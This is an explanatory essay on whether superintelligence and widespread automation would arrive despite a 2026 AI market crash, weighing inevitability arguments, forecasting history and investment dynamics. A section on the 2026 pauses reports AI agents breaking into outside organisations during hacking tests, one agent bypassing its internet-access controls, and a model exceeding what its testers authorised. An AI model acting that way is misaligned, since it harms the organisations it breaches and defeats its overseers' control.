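# Whether superintelligence and widespread automation will arrive regardless of the current AI hype

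## What the question means

In the autumn of 2026, the share prices of artificial intelligence (AI) companies fell sharply, while AI systems' test scores and spending on the data centres that run them kept rising. The boom had begun in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others have since built far more capable systems, and investors have put large sums into these companies and the chips and buildings they need. Many people in the industry expect this work to produce machines that outdo humans at nearly every kind of thinking, and some expect this within a few years.

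People disagree, with great confidence on both sides, about whether superintelligence and widespread automation will arrive even if the AI boom collapses. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "superintelligence", "bubble" and especially "regardless" have several meanings.

### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Such a system would outdo the best mathematicians at mathematics, the best chemists at chemistry, and the best experts in almost every other field. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, because it only plays chess. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, has warned of a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

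Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. An AGI could keep a firm's books and translate its contracts as competently as a trained person in each job, without being the best in the world at either. Forecasters define these terms differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi uses "superintelligence" both for AI that can take over all of AI research and for AI that can do every task a person does on a computer. An AI that could take over the research might still fail at some other computer tasks, so a forecast date means little unless the forecaster says what AI is supposed to be able to do by then.

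Widespread automation means machines doing most of the tasks that people now do for pay. Staff at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether the models could replace them. They concluded that the models could not yet do so (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

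Partial automation is already common, and it is easy to mistake for full automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimate of how often its agents (AI systems that carry out a job over many steps) finish a research task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the figure rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. A researcher with such an agent delegates part of her work, but she still does the rest and keeps her job.

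AGI and widespread automation can also arrive separately. An AGI could exist for years before most firms used it, and many specialised machines, such as warehouse robots, could together take over most paid tasks without any of them being an AGI.

Transformative AI can be defined economically as AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters often quantify this as growth in world output of 20–30% a year. At 25% a year, output would double in just over three years, compared with about 23 years at the recent rate of roughly 3%.

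Hype means claims, expectations and prices that go beyond the evidence for them. A hyped claim can still turn out to be true. For example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, by working with the company's Claude system. The proof was unverified when Common Dreams reported his claim. Citing it then as proof that machines had overtaken mathematicians would have been hype, even if the proof later turned out to be correct.

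A bubble is a period when asset prices are well above what later profits turn out to justify. The usual example is the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. *Bubble or not, here are five predictions* (The National, 2026) points out that the crash wiped out trillions of dollars of market value, yet the internet went on to transform almost every industry. It rightly concludes that "are investors paying too much for AI companies?" and "will AI transform the economy?" are separate questions. Under this definition, nobody can be sure that prices were a bubble until the profits have arrived or failed to.

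A capability trend is the measured change over time in what the best AI systems can do. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single scale. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on that scale has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models came out. These models work through a problem at length before answering.

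METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon, which is easier to grasp than fourteen points on an index. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that succeeded around half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours.

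To get such a figure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the system's 50% horizon, the curve has this form:

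P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. If β is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour, so a horizon quoted without its success rate is close to useless.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human eight hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. METR warns that a system with this horizon can't necessarily do a full day's work in every job. METR's test tasks are self-contained and have results that a computer can check, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer who doesn't know the project, whereas most jobs involve other people and a lot of background knowledge. Horizons also differ enormously between kinds of task. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet for making coffee in the real world at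 about two minutes.

Finally, compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, testing and running AI systems. Training one large model can use tens of thousands of chips for months, and each answer it later gives a user takes a little more compute. Companies need money to pay for compute, and the stock market affects how much they can raise.

### Three readings of "regardless"

Someone who says that superintelligence will come regardless may be making any of three claims, and they need quite different support.

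The weakest claim is that the technology will arrive eventually, whatever markets do. The date might be 2030 or 2090. This claim could still be true if a crash bankrupted half the industry. The internet's history after the dotcom crash is an argument for eventual arrival, but people often use it to argue for something stronger.

Arrival on schedule is the claim that the technology will come at about the time people now expect, whatever markets do. Forecasts differ by decades, but people who make this claim usually have the near dates in mind. thezvi sees a substantial chance, though under 50%, that AI able to take over all of AI research will exist in 2027, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, provided that nobody acts to slow the work down. Supporting the claim requires showing either that the money will keep coming or that losing it would not matter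 much within a few years. A five-year delay would refute arrival on schedule but not the claim that the technology will arrive eventually.

Another possible meaning is inevitability, the claim that the technology will come whatever anyone decides, including governments and voters. The usual argument for it is the race between companies. *The artificial intelligence crash* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) argues that competitors cannot slow down unless they all agree to slow by the same amount at the same time, which would be very hard to arrange. This is a decent argument about competitors, but it does not cover a government ordering every company to stop at once, or lenders refusing to lend. The same column calls the boom a classic bubble and says a crash could come any week, so even by its account the race could end without any competitor choosing to end it.

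Someone can consistently accept eventual arrival and reject the rest. For example, a chip engineer might think that brains are physical systems, that no law of nature limits intelligence to brains, and that people will keep improving computers as long as they have uses for them. She would therefore expect superintelligence at some point. But she might also think that the present methods need another round or two of enormous data centres, that a crash would cancel those, and that researchers would then have to wait for chips to become cheap. If she thought a crash would move the date from 2030 to 2050, she would reject arrival on schedule.

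She expects superintelligence to come, but she rejects inevitability too, because she thinks the United States and China could ban the largest training runs if they wanted to. The two countries together have received about 82% of the world's AI compute since 2022 (summing the figures for each in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and a data centre large enough for such a run is hard to hide. She doubts that the two governments will impose a ban.

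Some people with much shorter timelines than hers also think the outcome is open. Common Dreams reports that Wang declared that superintelligence "is arriving" and, in the same post, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design their own better successors, less than a year away. The post then lists ways this might not happen, and the first two are that outsiders could stop the companies and that the companies could choose to stop. People can therefore expect superintelligence soon without believing it is inevitable, though both opponents and enthusiasts sometimes argue as if the first belief implied the second.

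### Investment as input and as signal

Money and technology are linked in two ways, and a fall in share prices means something different in each.

AI progress depends partly on investment. Money buys chips, electricity and researchers' time, which let a company run more experiments and train larger models, and some of these turn out better than the last ones. If the money runs out, some of that progress won't happen, however promising the technology was. The effect takes time to appear, because a data centre that was nearly complete before a crash may well open after it. How much a cut would reduce progress depends on how far better methods can replace more chips.

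Investment is also a signal of what investors believe about progress. In textbook terms a share price is the sum of the profits that investors expect from the company, with distant profits counting for less:

price = Σ E[profit in year *t*] / (1 + *r*)^*t*

E[...] stands for what investors expect on average, and *r* is the yearly return they demand. Someone who thinks that investors are well informed can take a fall in the price as evidence that AI will do less than they had hoped, or do it later. (To be consistent, that person should have taken the earlier rise as evidence of the opposite.)

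But the formula contains profits and a rate of return, and no term for what AI systems can do. A profit of $100 ten years away is worth about $61 today if *r* is 5%, and about $46 if *r* is 8%. A rise in *r* alone can therefore cut a share price by about a quarter, even if nobody changes their opinion of the technology. Fierce competition can also lower share prices if customers get the benefit of a useful technology and its makers earn little from it. In autumn 2026, investors had plenty to react to besides the quality of AI systems. In *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, Bomey (2026) mentions tightening credit, a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and a midterm election in which voters backed moratoriums on data centres.

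Spending on AI infrastructure can grow even as investors become more pessimistic about it. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that five technology giants had more than doubled their quarterly spending on property and equipment within a year, while 52% of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big data-centre operators to announce a cut within six months.

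But a bad enough market signal eventually reduces the money available for AI development. A company whose shares have fallen raises less by selling new ones, and its lenders may charge more interest, so it can afford fewer chips. In *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?*, Pretentious Penguin (2026), a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, raised the possibility that superintelligence would be likely within one to five years if investment kept up its pace, but that investors are for now unwilling to pay for the compute. If so, investors' doubts would delay superintelligence, and the delay would seem to confirm those doubts.

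### The main views

Five positions recur in the debate, and some of them are compatible with one another.

- Superintelligence and widespread automation will come whatever happens to the boom, because the knowledge and the reasons for building them would survive a crash.
- The forecasts are themselves part of the hype, and stretch a few impressive results into predictions that the evidence cannot carry.
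- The technology is real, but it will change the economy slowly, because its performance in actual work trails its performance on tests (a gap that Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says is growing) and because firms take years to reorganise around a new tool.
- The technology may be close, but its date depends on continued investment, so a long slump would put it off by years.
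- Superintelligence could come soon if nobody intervenes, and governments or the companies themselves are able to prevent that.

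## The case that they will arrive whatever happens to the boom

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the boldest case that the automation of work can be delayed but not prevented. It argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose, including machines that can do virtually every job. The paper doesn't argue separately for superintelligence, but machines that could do every job, including AI research, would bring it much closer.

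The three run Mechanize, a start-up whose stated aim is to fully automate the economy, and they end their essay by inviting software engineers to work there. They benefit if engineers believe that somebody will build these machines anyway, which is a good reason to check the argument but doesn't make it wrong.

They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but the water reaches the valley floor in the end. They don't discuss a stock market crash, which would presumably be one more barrier. The argument has five steps:

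1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so inventions come in an order that nobody chose. Nobody could make a telescope before people could grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier pieces exist, somebody soon takes the next step, and often several people take it independently.
3. Societies that have no contact with one another end up with much the same technologies.
4. People can give up a technology only if a substitute does about the same job at about the same price.
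5. Machines that replace workers have no such substitute, because they will out-compete tools that merely help workers.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step of the argument. Even Drago (2025) accepts most of it in *Technocalvinism*, an essay attacking the argument as a whole. He replies that people at any stage can still choose which of the possible technologies to develop next. For example, programmers can develop tools for defending computers before tools for attacking them. The essay was published by the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists. Drago co-founded a company that builds AI to assist individual people, so he has a commercial interest too.

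### Whether simultaneous invention makes a technology unavoidable

Barnett and colleagues support the second step with cases in which different people invented the same thing at nearly the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office for nearly identical telephones, Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth.

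Merton (1963), a sociologist of science, remarked that scientists, historians, lawyers and others had pointed out this pattern repeatedly over the previous century and a half. But even a long list of coincidences can't show how common they are.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the writer Brian Potter examined about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found that other people had worked on the same thing in 105 cases, and that more than one inventor succeeded or came close in 72 (38%). Lemley gives a much higher share in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He says surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time.

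*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) analyses more than 40 million journal articles. It counts papers as a multiple discovery if they independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations, and it concludes that most breakthroughs are multiple discoveries. This is weaker evidence than the aluminium case, because two papers can displace the same earlier work without containing the same idea.

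Independent discovery is much rarer in ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several estimates of the rate. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that a researcher had about a 2.5% chance of being beaten to the result on any one project. In structural biology, where researchers log almost every protein structure they work out, separate teams reached the same result for 2.9% of proteins. For American patents, the figure was around 0.02%.

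Clancy then works out what such rates would mean if the first discoverer had never lived. If *p* is the chance in any year that somebody else makes the discovery, and *p* stays constant, the chance that nobody makes it in *n* years is:

P(nobody finds it) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 2–3%, a discovery has a 54–67% chance of still being missing after twenty years. At 10%, Clancy's illustrative figure for an important idea, the chance falls to 12%. A higher *p* is reasonable for important ideas because they attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Potter counted only famous inventions, which probably explains most of the gap between Potter's figures and Clancy's.

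Superintelligence is about as obvious a goal as any inventor has ever had, and several of the world's richest companies are pursuing it. If one of them closed tomorrow, another would very likely make the discoveries it was about to make. Barnett and colleagues seem to be right about this.

The exception is discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, which Clancy thinks are the most likely to be missed because few people look for them. Plenty of teams will find superintelligence if it needs only more of what the companies already do, but it could take a long time if it needs an idea that looks like a curiosity today. Potter is less worried, because his list includes inventions whose value people recognised late, such as electrical induction, and more than one person still often made them independently, though he calls this weak evidence.

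Even a very high rate of simultaneous invention would leave a large gap in the argument. Bell and Gray's simultaneous invention of the telephone shows that it was ready to be invented in 1876, but not that it was unavoidable, because nobody was trying to stop it. Lists of inventions also include only things that somebody invented, so we can't use them to count the possible technologies that never were.

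Having several inventors at work protects a technology against the loss of one of them, but not against a crash that hits them all at once. Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell were both working on the telephone, and Gray didn't depend on Bell's bankers. The big AI companies, by contrast, compete for the same investors' money and buy many of their chips from the same supplier, so a bad enough slump would slow all of them together.

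Barnett and colleagues use GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, as an example from AI. They estimate that the compute needed to train it first became available around 2020, and they point out that OpenAI trained it just two years later. If invention follows that quickly once the compute exists, then anything that delays the compute, including a lack of money, delays the invention. A lack of suitable materials can also delay an invention for a long time. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, but Potter thinks he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one. Bell Labs filed its own patent in 1948.

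### Societies that had no contact

The third step compares the Aztecs with the Spanish, whose civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Barnett and colleagues point out that both nevertheless had irrigated farms, cities on a grid, currency, the concept of zero, monarchs, tax officials and professional armies. They infer that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution.

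Drago answers with the example of the wheel, which the peoples of Mesoamerica put on toys but didn't use for transport, even though the Maya built a straight paved road more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago is unconvinced, since people can push wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He adds that the recipe for the Romans' extremely durable concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years.

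A defender of the essay can reply that Mexico City is full of cars today, and that the essay's claim was only meant to be right "to a first approximation". That's fair, but the approximation is very loose. In 1519 Spain had ocean-going ships, guns and steel and the Aztecs had none of these, while some Old World societies had already had most of the things on the shared list for many centuries. If separate societies arrive at the same technologies a thousand years apart, their convergence doesn't help predict whether AI will automate most work by 2035 or by 2135.

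There are smaller versions of the same experiment in modern science. Clancy describes research on the First World War, which cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and its allies. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two sides worked on increasingly different subjects as the war went on. The Cold War had a similar effect on mathematics. When it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

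*Are Technologies Inevitable?* (Clancy) concludes that policy can probably have a big effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to turn up eventually in one form or another. This seems about right. It supports the view that superintelligence and widespread automation will arrive eventually, but doesn't tell us when.

### What a crash would leave behind

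People can reject the image of the stream and the valley and still think that AI would outlast the boom. On this more modest view, a crash would ruin many investors and delay the technology for some time, but it wouldn't destroy what they had paid for. Researchers have published many of the main methods. A trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy. A bankrupt company's chips still work, and whoever buys them from its creditors may get them cheaply.

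It is hard to see how a financial crash alone could make people forget how to build a chatbot, because thousands of copies of the instructions are stored on computers around the world. The Romans had no such copies when their recipe for concrete was lost. A failed company's unpublished methods might still scatter with its staff, and a data centre would slowly lose its value if nobody replaced its ageing chips.

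However, a crash would leave only the AI that existed just before it, which could not yet do most paid work. How long it would take to develop AI that could, without the boom's money, depends on how much progress relies on spending.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a stronger claim in *Progression of the Inevitable*, some years before Mechanize existed. He argued that measurable trends in technology hold steady even when people try to shift them, and his example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If AI progress were like that, a crash would hardly show up in the trend. Chips kept improving through the dotcom crash, but by then they had customers all over the economy, whereas the largest AI training runs depend on a handful of companies that are spending ahead of their profits.

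### Whether anyone has ever held a technology back

Even if the technology would survive a crash, people could still decide to stop it. Barnett and colleagues accept that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but say it could do so because coal, oil, gas and dams also make electricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They also cite other failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but couldn't contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years.

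The press, the machines and the encryption software already existed when governments tried to control them, and all were fairly easy to copy. A government that wants to prevent superintelligence has to stop people from building it for the first time, which currently takes an enormous data centre. Preventing this looks easier than stopping people from sharing software.

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, and they give some support to both sides. Most countries that could have built a bomb never did, and the world's stockpile is well below its Cold War peak, so restraint is possible. But one country was enough to bring the bomb into existence, and superintelligence would likewise need only one builder.

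Silk is an older case, and it counts against the view that controls always fail quickly. China kept the method of making it secret from the West for many centuries, even though foreigners would have paid a lot for it and had nothing quite like silk. The secret eventually got out, but too late to help a Roman who wanted to make silk.

Human cloning is the hardest case for Barnett and colleagues. It has probably been feasible for about a generation, yet nobody is known to have done it. They reply that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give a country any real advantage, so a generation of restraint is little evidence about technologies that bring immediate benefits.

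The reply is partly right. A cloned genius would still need twenty years to grow up and be educated, and few governments plan that far ahead, so cloning is a poor test of whether people can resist a quick and overwhelming advantage. But that leaves few good tests of the question, and the essay's confident title rests on a handful of cases, most of them about copying. It's also odd to dismiss a delay of a generation, since delaying superintelligence by thirty years would matter a great deal to almost everyone now alive.

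Drago calls the position unfalsifiable. Whether people developed a technology early or could have built it and didn't, the position's defenders can say that it offered no decisive advantage. This is a good objection to the way the essay handles history, because Barnett and colleagues judge which technologies were decisive after seeing what happened to them. The objection works less well for AI, because they have said in advance that AI will give a decisive advantage and that attempts to forgo it will fail. A ban that held for decades would prove them wrong.

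Drago also gives positive examples. Governments subsidised wind and solar power for years before either could compete with coal, and the United States put people on the moon with little regard for profit. He includes the AI industry, which owes a lot to Google's decision to publish the design behind today's language models and to OpenAI's first donors. He says these choices brought general intelligence decades closer. His evidence is that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020, but that may only mean their earlier forecasts were wrong.

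In all of these examples, people made a technology arrive sooner. Barnett and colleagues already agree that people can do this, and they are hiring engineers to do it. The examples are therefore evidence against a fixed order of invention, but they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone can hold a technology back permanently.

Keller is a self-described technological determinist who thinks that the way a society produces things largely shapes its politics, but *Water Above the Ocean* still disputes the comparison of technological progress to a stream. Plenty of water never reaches the bottom of the sea, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live without much of modern technology. Keller also argues that how a change happens matters even when the change is inevitable. In Keller's example, Britain was always going to lose its empire, but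 Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Faster automation gives a society less time to prepare, so someone who speeds it up is responsible for that even if automation was coming anyway.

### Whether full automation beats assistance

The last step in Mechanize's argument is that firms that replace workers will, in the long run, outcompete firms that only equip them. Barnett and colleagues use room cleaning as an example. A company can give a cleaner a better vacuum, but every room still needs a person in it. If the company instead builds a robot that does the whole job, a factory can make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

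The example assumes what is in dispute, that somebody can build such a robot and run it for less than a cleaner with a vacuum costs. If someone can, the conclusion mostly follows. Drago doubts that this will happen soon. He argues that tools that assist people have more potential customers, so their makers get more feedback and improve them faster, much as solar panels became cheaper as people bought more of them. He also thinks workers will pay well for anything that keeps them employable.

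This could keep people in work for a good while, but it's hard to see why it would last. A company that sells an assistant learns which parts of the job the human still does, and it can then try to automate them. Drago thinks assistance can stay competitive for a long time, perhaps forever, though he admits he can't guarantee it.

His argument about people is stronger. Few researchers can push AI forward, and he reports that one of them turned down a billion dollars from Meta. If progress depends on so few people, it matters what they decide to build. He adds that anyone who thought automation inevitable wouldn't need to recruit for it, and he compares Mechanize to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. This last point is unfair, because someone can believe that automation is coming and still want it sooner, or want to be the person who profits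 from it.

Law and organised labour could also slow the replacement of workers. Keller expects truck drivers' unions to fight self-driving vehicles and doctors to fight losing work to nurses and assistants. Keller thinks the drivers will lose, but that people will die in avoidable road accidents in the meantime.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of this debate took place in October 2025. Within a year, the leading companies had begun to halt some of their own work, a first test of the claim that the technology will come whatever anyone decides.

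Security incidents during tests delayed OpenAI and Anthropic by weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations during tests, paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

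OpenAI's second pause had no fixed end. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed the controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It also shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says the model had not reliably stayed within what its testers authorised.

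OpenAI made sacrifices in taking these decisions, which are evidence against the idea that companies are powerless to change course. But OpenAI said it would start again once it trusted its safeguards, and its rivals didn't wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. This is roughly what Barnett and colleagues would have predicted.

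Anthropic's rules for itself also support this case. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February the company dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to deal with this problem in September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing AI development rather than stopping it. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The other two proposals need rivals and governments to agree, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta soon suggested that an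 industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

President Trump promised on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on superintelligence, but neither had agreed to slow down.

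This refusal doesn't prove that governments can't stop AI, because this government didn't try. Barnett and colleagues could answer that it didn't try because it feared falling behind China, which is the pressure they describe. That may well be the reason, but an agreement with China could reduce that fear, and the talks make an agreement at least conceivable.

The delay and limited control seen so far in 2026 have all come from companies acting on their own products. A harder test began in November, when midterm voters backed moratoriums on data centres, as Bomey reported. Companies can't end a moratorium when they feel ready, as they can with their own pauses. Barnett and colleagues can add another example to their list if the companies simply build elsewhere, but they would find moratoriums that spread and last for years much harder to explain than cloning.

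## Two sceptical views of the forecasts

Barnett and colleagues address whether anyone could stop the automation of work. Many sceptics don't consider that question because they don't trust the forecasts. Some dismiss the forecasts as advertising, while others think only that firms will be slow to use what laboratories produce. Rapid progress in the laboratory would count against the first view much more than the second.

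### Who gains from the forecasts

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that the belief in inevitable superintelligence is a product of the companies that profit from it. Noema magazine published his essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, in December 2025.

O'Sullivan points out that the loudest predictions come from people building the systems, such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Their companies have yet to show that they can make a profit, and investors may overlook that if they think a company is making humanity's last invention. O'Sullivan thinks warnings of disaster also help the companies, because each can present itself as the only one responsible enough to build something so dangerous.

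He argues that the belief then reinforces itself. Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers go where the money is, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms, while other kinds of AI research are underfunded. He also finds the usual forecast of five to twenty years suspiciously convenient, because it's close enough to justify spending now but too far away for anyone to be held accountable for it.

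In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly criticise writers who treat AGI as a "philosopher's stone" that will dissolve every human institution. They take the term from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies.

O'Sullivan's best evidence about motives comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and Altman was soon back in charge. O'Sullivan concludes that the talk of saving humanity gave way as soon as it threatened profits. He may well be right, but OpenAI's treatment of its board is weak evidence about what its machines will be able to do in 2035.

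A speaker's interest does affect how much we should learn from what he says. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows by how much:

odds that AGI is near, after he says so = odds before × P(he says so, if it is near) / P(he says so, if it isn't)

If Altman would predict AGI whether or not it was near, the fraction is 1, and his prediction should not change our opinion. The prediction would count against AGI only if he were less likely to make it when AGI was near, and nobody claims that. His interest is therefore a reason to ignore his prediction and look for other evidence.

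Much of the other evidence comes from people with nothing to sell. O'Sullivan himself traces the idea of self-improving machines to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, who had no AI company to promote. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, surveys both AI experts and people it chose for their accurate predictions on other subjects. Sceptics can also have financial interests, since some sell books and newsletters.

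O'Sullivan's argument works better against the claim that superintelligence is inevitable than against the forecasts. If predictions attract the money that makes them come true, then superintelligence could arrive partly because people expected it, and a crash or a determined government could interrupt this process. He says that nobody yet understands what kind of systems the companies are building, and that the public should decide whether to build them. He doesn't claim that AGI is impossible.

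### What the old forecasts got wrong

O'Sullivan also says that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, and that they keep pushing the date back. Muehlhauser (2016) investigated claims like this for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, by tracing famous predictions to their original sources. He found that there was a period of hype, but that it was shorter than is commonly believed.

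The first wave of optimism about AI ran from about 1956 to 1973. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good expected someone to build a machine that could design better machines, which would set off an "explosion" of progress and leave people with no need to work. In 1962 he guessed this would happen in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994.

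Experts as a group were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. Most respondents were therefore wrong to expect such machines by 2022, though the 42% who expected a longer wait were right.

Two of the most quoted predictions are weaker evidence than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so it isn't clear that he meant anything like AGI.

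The other is from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Darrach was not a careful reporter. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", and he wrote that a robot which could barely get down a straight corridor would be able to travel about the moon for months.

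After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the coming decades. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser used has only three individual predictions of it made between 1971 and 1992. AI boomed again in the early 1980s, but mostly around "expert systems", programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on one narrow subject. One was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues what would happen if expectations rose too high.

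The saying that AGI has always been twenty years away is therefore mostly false. One generation of researchers was badly overconfident, and hardly any of their successors made such forecasts for the next two decades. Many of the early optimists also made the same mistake of thinking that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Their failures are closer to one wrong guess than to dozens of independent ones, so they are weak evidence that today's forecasters will fail too. The surviving forecasts are also a poor sample. About 70% of the 65 that Muehlhauser examined came from the first AI scientists, one circle of futurists, or a single blogger's interviews.

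People may be repeating the mistake about chess with other tests. AI companies have emphasised their systems' exam results, but Narayanan points out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a talk at a World Bank conference. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw the problem with the AI methods of the 1960s in 1965. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely right, for roughly the right reasons, and that AI researchers made little effort to reply.

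Sceptics have also made mistakes. In 1961 Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's about the limits of formal systems ruled out intelligent machines, without explaining why it didn't also rule out intelligent brains. He seemed to think that machines couldn't learn, yet admitted that some programs had already learned to play draughts. More recently, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress, judging by how well AI systems had recently done on benchmarks.

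### Whether language models are a dead end

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus object on technical grounds that don't depend on anyone's motives. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). These models learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. He thinks people learn most of what they know about the physical world by watching it and acting in it, so a model trained mostly on text will lack the knowledge it needs to plan.

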